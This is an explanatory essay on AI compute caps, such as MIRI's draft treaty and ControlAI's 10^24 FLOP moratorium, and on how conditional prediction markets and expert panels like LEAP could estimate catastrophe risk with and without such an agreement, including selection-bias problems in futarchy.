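# How an international cap on AI compute would change forecasts of AI catastrophe

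## What a compute cap is and what a conditional risk forecast states

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power, or compute, that may be used for artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, want the United States and China to write such a limit into a treaty. No such cap is in force. The closest existing rules attach duties to large training runs but do not forbid any. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the American version, an executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) that told developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act also has a numerical threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), both rules relied on figures that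 developers reported themselves.

To judge whether a compute cap would make the world safer, forecasters compare two conditional forecasts, the probability of a catastrophe if an international cap agreement exists and the probability if it does not. These probabilities mean little unless the forecaster specifies which limit and which catastrophe they refer to.

### Compute and how to count it

The technical inputs to AI systems are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to confiscate. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that a handful of firms make, and Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can therefore find, count and withhold them. Compute is used for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests. One training run takes far more compute than one answer,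 but models give so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP per second as a flow: a machine that runs at one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. A treaty can limit either quantity, and a limit on speed also restrains the size of training runs, because a slow cluster needs years to finish a large one.

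### Four kinds of limit

Most proposals would cap the number of FLOP that anyone may use to train a single model. Such a rule does not limit the number of training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one data center could already complete more than 20 runs a month the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and expected another to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Under a cap on single runs, a company could keep data centers of that size, use them for permitted experiments and serve any number of customers.

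A cap on the stock of chips limits hardware, through production quotas or a ceiling on what each country may hold. It is a rarer idea: *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found chip production caps in two. A stock cap would have to stop very fast growth. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates, the total peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, rose 4.6-fold because memory and the links between chips also improved (reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). A ceiling written in peak operations per second would not have counted much of that second increase.

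A government might instead set a required share, obliging AI companies to spend, say, half their compute on safety research or on serving customers. Sastry and colleagues discuss, in general terms, steering compute toward safe and beneficial uses. A required share doesn't limit total compute, so if a company's compute grows 2.6-fold in a year and half stays reserved, the half available for making models more capable also grows 2.6-fold.

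A pause is a halt to improvements in frontier capabilities, whatever the means. A run cap alone does not produce one, because even a limit below the size of today's usual runs would let AI improve through better data and better algorithms (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues 2025) relies on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a permitted run after three years would match the capability of a 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run at the start, and after a little over six years it would match that of a 10^27 FLOP run. The rate is an average over past years, and a cap might well slow it, since researchers try out many new methods at large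 scale. Progress can also be faster than the average, since a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

### Two proposals at 10^24 FLOP

In 2023, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposed a global cap for the British government's AI Safety Summit. In the current version, *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) sets a "moratorium threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. He also sets a lower "danger threshold" but gives no number for it. Between the two thresholds, a developer must first convince a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Developers below the danger threshold carry on as before.

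The ban would exempt only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which could train larger models in a closed facility under international control. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI in every domain.) MAGIC would also revise the threshold as algorithms improve. Because frontier development would continue at MAGIC, a forecast of the remaining risk has to include the possibility of an accident there.

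The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains these training rules:

- Parties prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a finished model, and the draft extends the term to all training of models that existed before the agreement.
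- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, although the draft's own notes speak of reporting without approval.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free.

The draft limits post-training separately because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A treaty cannot recall public weights, but it can forbid large modifications to them. Using existing models stays legal. Clusters faster than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia data-center chip, must be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which makes its cap on training runs close to a pause. Scher and colleagues call the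 draft's numbers their best guess and expect them to need revision.

The restrictions in both proposals start well below the amount of compute now used to train leading AI models. The figures in the table are outside estimates, because companies rarely publish their training compute. The estimates for OpenAI's models come from an explainer in the Italian weekly Internazionale, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

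| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 | Internazionale |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Internazionale |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 500 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10^27 | almost 1,000 | Internazionale |

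Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so each year without an agreement increases the reduction that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would instead hold the largest training runs at roughly their current size, so a forecaster should give different probabilities of catastrophe under the two caps.

### From a cap to a lower risk

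The main argument for a cap is that it gives safety researchers and governments more time. Larger training runs have regularly produced more capable systems, so limiting their size slows the growth of capability, and dangerous systems arrive later or only after the parties raise the limit. Meanwhile, safety researchers can work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and governments can set up inspectorates and emergency procedures. Scher and colleagues consider this time very important because they think alignment methods will be developed on systems too weak to seize power, and will then have to work on the first attempt with systems that could.

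A cap might also ease the pressure to race. A developer who fears the technology but expects rivals to continue gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement not enforced in other countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. If each side can check that the other has stopped, each has less reason to skimp on safety work for fear of falling behind.

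Any of these steps can fail. Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. If a dangerous model already exists when the cap takes effect, limits on training are not enough, and the treaty has to restrict inference as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), which adopts MIRI's scheme, would permit inference because it judges that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous.

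People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Some safety researchers think a few years would do, because AI systems could perform much of the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Finke notes that if a cap has a fixed expiry date, developers could use its last years to prepare for a burst of development. The cap would then only delay part of the risk, and a forecast that stops before the expiry would overstate how much the agreement reduces it.

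### What a conditional forecast has to fix

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming a stated condition holds. Here it is P(C | A), the probability of catastrophe C given agreement A. This is separate from the probability of the agreement itself, so a forecaster can think a treaty almost impossible and still estimate the risk of catastrophe under one.

The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that regulators have AI models with access to companies' internal records estimate the probability of disasters, and intervene when an estimate is high. These forecasts have to be as exact as a contract on a prediction market, where people bet money on the answer. His table lists five parts that a forecast must specify, using an imagined model called GPT-7 as the example. The right-hand column below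 fills in the same parts for a US–China cap and adds a sixth, the scenario for comparison. The dates and death toll in that column are illustrative.

| Part | Abaluck's example | A question about a US–China cap |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | By January 1, 2028, the United States and China have brought into force a binding agreement that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP and lets each inspect the other's declared data centers. Later cheating or withdrawal does not void the condition |
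| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An event, or a chain of connected events, kills at least 800 million people within twelve months |
| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 | Between January 1, 2028, and December 31, 2040 |
| Geographic scope | Anywhere in the world | Anywhere in the world, whichever country developed the AI |
| Causal role of AI | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor | An AI system is a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor, through its own actions or those of its users |
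| Comparison | None | No such agreement is in force on January 1, 2028; the outcome, horizon, scope and causal role are the same |

To answer the complete question, a forecaster estimates the probability of the outcome both if the condition holds and in the comparison scenario.

Small changes in wording can change the answers substantially. The condition above requires only that the agreement enter into force, so the first probability includes worlds in which one side cheats in 2031. If the condition required both sides to comply until 2040, the forecaster would be estimating risk under a much better treaty. The comparison scenario also has to specify what happens instead. As written, it includes unrestricted racing, a looser cap at 10^26 FLOP, and the same treaty arriving in 2030. A forecaster who considers only racing will report too large a gap between the two probabilities.

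Abaluck does not compare probabilities under different rules because his forecasts are meant as a warning. He concedes that, in principle, a decision-maker needs to know how each possible rule would change the probability of catastrophe, and adds that such estimates depend heavily on the details of the rule.

Even a precisely worded question can be hard to resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. The threshold and deadline are exact, but companies often keep their training compute secret, so the answer may depend on an outside estimate. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, almost 10^27 FLOP, shows how close to the threshold a model can be.

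Many published risk estimates state no condition at all. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%. A number of that kind blends the two futures:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

The last factor is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without the agreement. When an agreement looks unlikely, the overall risk is close to the baseline. If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of an agreement at 5%, the baseline can be at most about 21%, even if the agreement would remove the danger entirely.

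The gap between baseline risk and risk under the agreement can be stated in percentage points or as a relative reduction. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 2% to 1% both halve the risk, but the first is a drop of 20 percentage points and the second a drop of one. If Amodei's range were the baseline, a treaty that halved the risk would lower it by 5 percentage points at the lower end and 12.5 at the upper end. Two forecasters who expect the same relative reduction from a cap can therefore disagree about how many percentage points of risk it removes, because their baselines differ.

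## Conditional markets, and why risk given an agreement is not the effect of the agreement

Prices on a prediction market can be read as probabilities. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a catastrophe sells for 15 cents, the traders jointly put the probability near 15%. A conditional market works the same way, except that the exchange refunds all bets if a stated condition fails. Comparing the risk with and without a US–China agreement requires two of these markets. In one, the exchange refunds all bets unless the agreement comes into force, so the price estimates P(C | A). In the other, it refunds them if the agreement does come into force, so the price estimates P(C | not A).

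Ordinary contracts can yield the same numbers. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson explained how, using war and American troop movements as his example. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is an agreement costs 25 cents, and one that pays $1 if there is both an agreement and a catastrophe costs 3.8 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a risk of about 15% given an agreement.

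On the forecasting site Metaculus, people enter probabilities instead of trading, and conditional questions come in pairs. In one pair, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The condition came true, no treaty followed, and the site annulled the 5% forecast, so its accuracy can never be tested. Any pair of questions about an AI agreement has the same problem, because only one of the two conditions can come true.

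### Questions on Manifold and Metaculus

No conditional question with more than a few participants seems to ask for the risk of AI catastrophe given a treaty, a compute cap or a pause. The nearest is *Conditional on the following events* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, which asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In May 2026 the price was 66% if an AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and 4% if the response is not insufficient. Only two people had traded. The question originated with the Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) for *Conditional Trees*, to find questions whose answers would change people's views on AI risk. Even with thousands of traders, the gap between 66%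 and 4% would be weak evidence of a treaty's effect, because governments can respond well without a treaty and people are more likely to call a response sufficient if humanity survived.

Other questions treat the agreement as the outcome rather than the condition. In September 2025, Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* had an "effective international moratorium" at 17%, with 28 traders. That is the probability that a moratorium was the reason, given survival, whereas a forecast about a cap needs the probability of survival given the cap. In July 2025, 52 Metaculus forecasters gave American compute restrictions before 2050 a 30% chance if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if they don't. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* has no condition, and in October 2024 forecasters put the chance at 20% by 2030.

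### Alarming worlds and calm worlds

Even if traders priced both branches perfectly, the two prices would not measure the effect of the agreement, because the circumstances that lead governments to sign also affect the risk. A frightening turn in AI, for example, makes both a treaty and a catastrophe more likely.

Forecasters expect this kind of selection. At a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, the median forecast for American limits on training compute by 2025 was 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise. A "moderate catastrophe" was any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a leader or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants repeatedly said that a warning shot would win support for policies that were then politically out of reach. Only five or six people answered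 a typical question.

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. There are two possible worlds, and the agreement lowers the risk in both.

| World | Probability | Chance that governments sign | Risk without agreement | Risk with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Out of 1,000 such worlds, 300 are alarming, and 180 of those have an agreement. Of the 700 calm ones, 70 have an agreement. So 72% of the worlds with an agreement are alarming, and the risk given an agreement is 0.72 × 20% + 0.28 × 3% = 15.2%. Among the 750 worlds without an agreement, only 16% are alarming, and the risk is 0.16 × 30% + 0.84 × 5% = 9.0%. A reader comparing the two prices would conclude that the agreement adds about 6 percentage points of risk.

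The causal effect is the change in risk when the mix of worlds stays fixed and only the agreement changes. With no agreement in any world, the risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. With an agreement in every world, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3% = 8.1%. The agreement therefore lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points, or about a third.

The agreement can wrongly look harmful even without an extreme gap in signing rates. If governments sign in 30% of alarming worlds and 10% of calm ones, as in the workshop's forecast, the conditional risk is 12.6% with an agreement and 11.3% without one.

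Selection can also make an agreement look more effective than it is. Perhaps treaties come from competent governments that trust each other, and such governments would manage AI well anyway. Suppose half of all worlds have governments like that and a 5% risk of catastrophe, the other half have careless governments and a 25% risk, and an agreement changes neither risk. If 40% of the competent worlds and 10% of the careless ones sign, the risk is 9% given an agreement and 17% given none, so the agreement appears to cut the risk almost in half even though it has no effect.

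It is hard to say which bias is larger for a US–China cap. The workshop forecast suggests that the first is larger, but a cap with mutual inspections also requires two governments able to cooperate, so the second must be present to some degree.

A real market from 2022 had the same ambiguity. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses prices that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The prices could have differed because the zone itself would lead to escalation, or because declaring it would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other dangerous steps.

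If the agreement has to be in force by January 1, 2028, and only later catastrophes count, then none of those catastrophes can have caused the agreement. But the same alarming conditions can still lead to both the agreement and a later catastrophe.

### Hanson and his critics

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use conditional prices to choose between policies. When a government does this, he calls it futarchy. He calls the problem above decision selection bias, and says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he considered it from the start. Others think it undermines the whole idea. In 2015, Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave an example in which a society that follows the prices makes the wrong decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight states the objection in the notation of causal inference. Markets estimate P(C | A), the probability of C if you observe A,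 but choosing a policy requires P(C | do(A)), the probability of C if you bring A about.

Dynomight argues that the bias remains even if the market's prices determine the decision, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if it lands heads. The coin with the higher-priced contract gets flipped, and holders of the other contract get their money back. A trader should pay more for coin B's contract, because if other people discover that the coin always lands heads, they bid the contract up and it pays $1, and if they discover that it always lands tails, the trader gets a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this as an actual market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Traders had bid B well above A before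 the reveal.

Hanson accepts the result but says it arises because information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. To avoid this, *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing clearly when the decision will be made. Hanson also thinks serious distortions are rare.

In the two-worlds example, Hanson's advice would work if people used the market prices from just before the signing. If traders knew by then that the world was alarming, the prices would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with the agreement and 30% without it. If they knew it was calm, the prices would be 3% and 5%. In both cases, the difference between the prices would match the agreement's actual effect. But people want to know what a cap would do years before anyone could sign it, and plenty of new information would emerge during years of negotiation.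 Governments would also have intelligence that traders lack. Traders in an early market on an AI treaty would therefore set prices before learning information that could affect the decision to sign, which is the order of events Hanson warns against.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and claims that the bias survives even when the market decides and nobody has inside knowledge. Its example is a rescue package before a possible economic crisis. Traders believe that approval would confirm the crisis, so they lower their forecasts for the economy given approval, and the market may reject a package that would have helped. A market could reject a helpful AI cap for the same reason. The field evidence is thin. Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them, and the less promising features traded too high. Traders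 may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature with some merit, but the company may also have cancelled some of those markets instead of paying them out, which would make the result harder to interpret.

### Randomizing the decision, or fixing the state of the world

If the decision to adopt the agreement were random, it would no longer depend on the state of the world. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a decision market that always chooses the action with the best price does not reliably reward truthful forecasts, and the usual fix is to give every action some chance of being chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to scientific studies. Each study might have a flat 5% chance of a replication attempt, and the market multiplies the payoffs by 20 for any study that researchers try to replicate, so traders have reason to forecast all the studies carefully.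 *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes take an action that traders forecast to be worse.

No government will sign a treaty because of a dice roll, but Hanson has a milder version in which an organization randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. In the two-worlds example, a market that paid out only on such rejections would give 23.0%, the risk without an agreement in worlds that were ready to sign. The risk with an agreement is 15.2%, so the agreement reduces risk by almost 8 points. This is larger than the average reduction of 4.4 points because most of the worlds that are ready to sign are alarming. The larger number is the relevant one for two governments deciding whether to sign a finished treaty.

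The random cases need their own market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if a coin flip decides 5% of all cases and the market lumps them in with the rest, the link between the state of the world and adoption weakens by only 5%. The prices in the example would become 14.6% and 9.1%, hardly better than before. But most bets in a separate market never settle, which makes manipulation cheap. If 1% of bets settle and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time in the remaining cases, a company could stake about 160 times the value of a contract on pushing the price its way before it expected to lose money. A chip maker that feared a cap would have a similar motive to manipulate the market.

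The outcome of a close vote is already somewhat random. Dynomight describes Hanson's suggestion for an election market that counts only if the result is nearly a tie. The same approach could work for a treaty vote in the US Senate. However, the next president may abandon a treaty that barely passes, so its effect could differ from that of a popular treaty.

The remaining statistical remedy is to condition on the state of the world as well as on the agreement. That takes four markets in the example, and the forecaster then averages their prices with the original weights:

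P(C | do(A)) = P(alarming) × P(C | A, alarming) + P(calm) × P(C | A, calm)

This gives 8.1% with an agreement, and the same sum for "not A" gives 12.5%. The adjustment works only if "alarming" captures everything that influences both the signing and the risk. A real question would need a measurable stand-in for "alarming", such as whether an AI incident has killed 1,000 people before 2028, but that leaves out secret intelligence and the temperament of leaders. The stand-in also has to come before the agreement. Conditioning on the size of the largest training run in 2030 would hide part of the cap's effect, because a cap works by changing that number. Dynomight dislikes this remedy for the same reasons that make observational studies hard to trust.

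### Bets on extinction, and questions without bets

All of these remedies assume that traders want to win their bets, but nobody who bets on extinction can collect. Traders who cared only about money would therefore pay nothing for a bet on extinction in either branch, and the two prices would be the same whatever the agreement did to the risk. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a list of extinction questions on Manifold, called them "mana-weighted polls".

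People who bet on survival can collect only if they wait until 2100. At 4% interest, $1 paid then is worth about 5.5 cents today. If a market puts extinction by 2100 at 40%, a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives costs 60 cents. Even someone certain of survival has no financial reason to buy it at that price, so the price goes uncorrected.

Markets on smaller or earlier outcomes avoid some of these problems. *The curve of AI death* offers markets on more testable events for that reason, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes paying experts according to observable proxies. For a cap, a proxy might be the number of serious loss-of-control incidents by 2032. Somebody would still have to judge how much a fall in incidents should change the estimated risk of extinction. "Self-resolving" markets pay forecasters without verifying the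 outcome, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that they reward truthful answers only if all participants start from the same prior beliefs, and people who disagree about AI extinction mostly start from different ones.

Instead of using bets, researchers can ask people for the counterfactual directly, for instance through an expert panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP. They might ask respondents to take the world they expect on January 1, 2028, and add a binding cap while leaving everything before that date unchanged. This wording removes the selection problem, but it creates a strange scenario in calm worlds, where governments would be bound by a treaty they never wanted and might not enforce. Researchers therefore need to specify how much political support the agreement has.

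*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability whether their own actions would change it. The paper recommends asking conditional questions about different diplomatic scenarios. These would help only if forecasters answer them as questions about cause and effect.

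Abaluck warned that such answers depend heavily on the details of the rule. For a compute cap, three possible limits on training runs, two on post-training and two inspection regimes make twelve different treaties, and each would need its own forecast. Markets would need enough traders for each treaty. Abaluck expects AI forecasters to cover more events than markets can, but in his 2026 comparison the best models only roughly matched the median member of the public and trailed the superforecasters.

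## Expert panels and forecasting workshops

Researchers can give every member of an expert panel the same scenario and ask for their reasons, without requiring anyone to place a bet that could never pay out. The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an initial panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

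LEAP's forecasters have estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress. LEAP does not appear to have published a forecast of the risk under an international agreement. Anyone using these forecasts to estimate the risk under a compute cap therefore has to assume how much the cap would slow AI progress.

### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth LEAP survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Its catastrophe question asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters answered for two versions of the year 2030. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant to human workers and no more than that. In the rapid version, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these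 medians for the experts:

| State of AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. Under rapid progress, nine of the ten percentage points of risk come after 2030, although the scenario only describes AI up to that year. The experts evidently think AI this capable would stay dangerous for decades. A cap that only delayed its arrival from 2030 to 2035 might remove just a small part of the difference between the two rows.

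In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt, which is also the main argument for a cap. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The forecasters' estimates for rapid progress already include some chance that governments act, perhaps even by agreeing on a cap. The 10% risk estimate would therefore presumably be higher if they had to assume that no agreement ever came.

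Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Their median probability for such an event by the end of 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A person can consistently think that a serious AI accident is likely and that a catastrophe on the 10% scale is very unlikely, so anyone forecasting what a cap would achieve has to specify which of the two they mean.

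The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, and their median was 15% under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If they are right, a cap might also change risks that other forecasters would attribute to war or disease.

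Earlier LEAP surveys covered robotics, the economy, AI research, timelines, and security and geopolitics. The ninth included a question about when a major government would restrict the release of a model, but forecasters did not estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without such a restriction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought that a binding international treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. Nobody has converted that forecast about governance into a probability of catastrophe.

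### From pace to a cap

Suppose that a cap reduces risk only by slowing AI down, and that slow progress is the only alternative to rapid progress. The risk by 2100 is then

P(C) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

If rapid progress has a 50% chance, the risk by 2100 is 6%. If a cap lowers that chance to 20%, the risk falls to 3.6%, a 40% reduction. The same calculation for 2050 gives 3% without the cap and 1.8% with it. Even a cap that ruled out rapid progress would leave a 2% risk by 2100.

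The 50% and the 20% are invented. An early LEAP survey does not provide a real starting value, because its figures are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities of each scenario. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and 28% to choose the slow one. The blogger titotal explains the distinction in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to pick "rapid". The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stand.

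There is also a problem with the medians. The median expert under slow progress and the median expert under rapid progress can be different people, so a weighted average of the two medians may describe nobody's view. Take three invented forecasters whose medians match LEAP's:

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Risk if rapid progress has a 50% chance | Risk if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
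| A | 2% | 40% | 21% | 9.6% |
| B | 0.5% | 10% | 5.25% | 2.4% |
| C | 5% | 6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

Here the median risk falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The mean falls by 4.9, from 10.6% to 5.7%, because forecaster A expects a very large effect. LEAP's published medians don't show whether its experts are more like A or C. The institute could find out by calculating the difference for each respondent before taking a median, as it already did for AI's share of total risk.

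The calculation also omits the moderate scenario, which LEAP's panelists could choose too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes the institute for making panelists fit every possible future into three options. A cap might well turn rapid progress into moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress were 5% and the cap moved 30 percentage points of probability from rapid to moderate progress, the total risk would fall from 6% to 4.5%, a little over half the reduction in the first calculation.

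The hardest problem is that the pace of progress may be a proxy for other causes of risk. AI might advance quickly because companies are racing carelessly, or because AI systems turn out to be good at AI research, and either could make the world more dangerous at any pace. This is the same selection problem as before, but with rapid progress instead of the agreement. A forecaster who imagines slow progress probably also imagines that AI is harder to build than it looked. Under a cap, AI would be no harder to build and only the rules would slow it, so a covert project or a withdrawal from the treaty could bring rapid progress within a few years. The 2% might therefore be too low for a capped world. It might also be too high, because a capped world would have inspectors and some trust between governments, which the slow scenario doesn't include.

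### A panel on mitigation and a panel on acceleration

One large panel estimated risk under a vaguely defined change of policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. They estimated the probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 for each of 24 risks, first under business as usual and then assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Each expert rated only the risks in their own field.

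| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These probabilities are much higher than LEAP's because the definition of catastrophe is much broader. It includes 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Someone who expects a very expensive cyberattack by 2030 could give a high probability under this definition and a tiny one under LEAP's.

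The risk from competitive dynamics, meaning that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half. The scenario didn't mention a US–China agreement, which is supposed to ease that pressure, and most people wouldn't call a global ban on large training runs pragmatic. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and concede that experts may have imagined different policy packages. They also warn that the larger risks may have fallen further because they had further to fall. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, identifies competitive dynamics as one of the risks that cross borders and may need international coordination.

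A smaller study by METR (2025), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute dealt more directly with compute. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines physical compute with algorithmic progress, so doubling both the physical compute and the efficiency of the algorithm increases it fourfold.

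The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought that a sharp speedup in physical compute was unlikely and that better post-training was the most likely source of acceleration. A cap on chips, or on the size of initial training runs, would restrain post-training only indirectly. MIRI's draft treaty would restrain it more directly because it includes a separate limit on post-training.

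Participants then estimated the chance of four extreme events, among them a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When told to assume the acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, but the superforecasters' estimates still rose very little in percentage points. If this pattern held for a compute cap, the two groups might roughly agree on the relative reduction in risk but disagree about whether the cap was worth having. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The groups also interpreted the condition differently. Most experts took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split.

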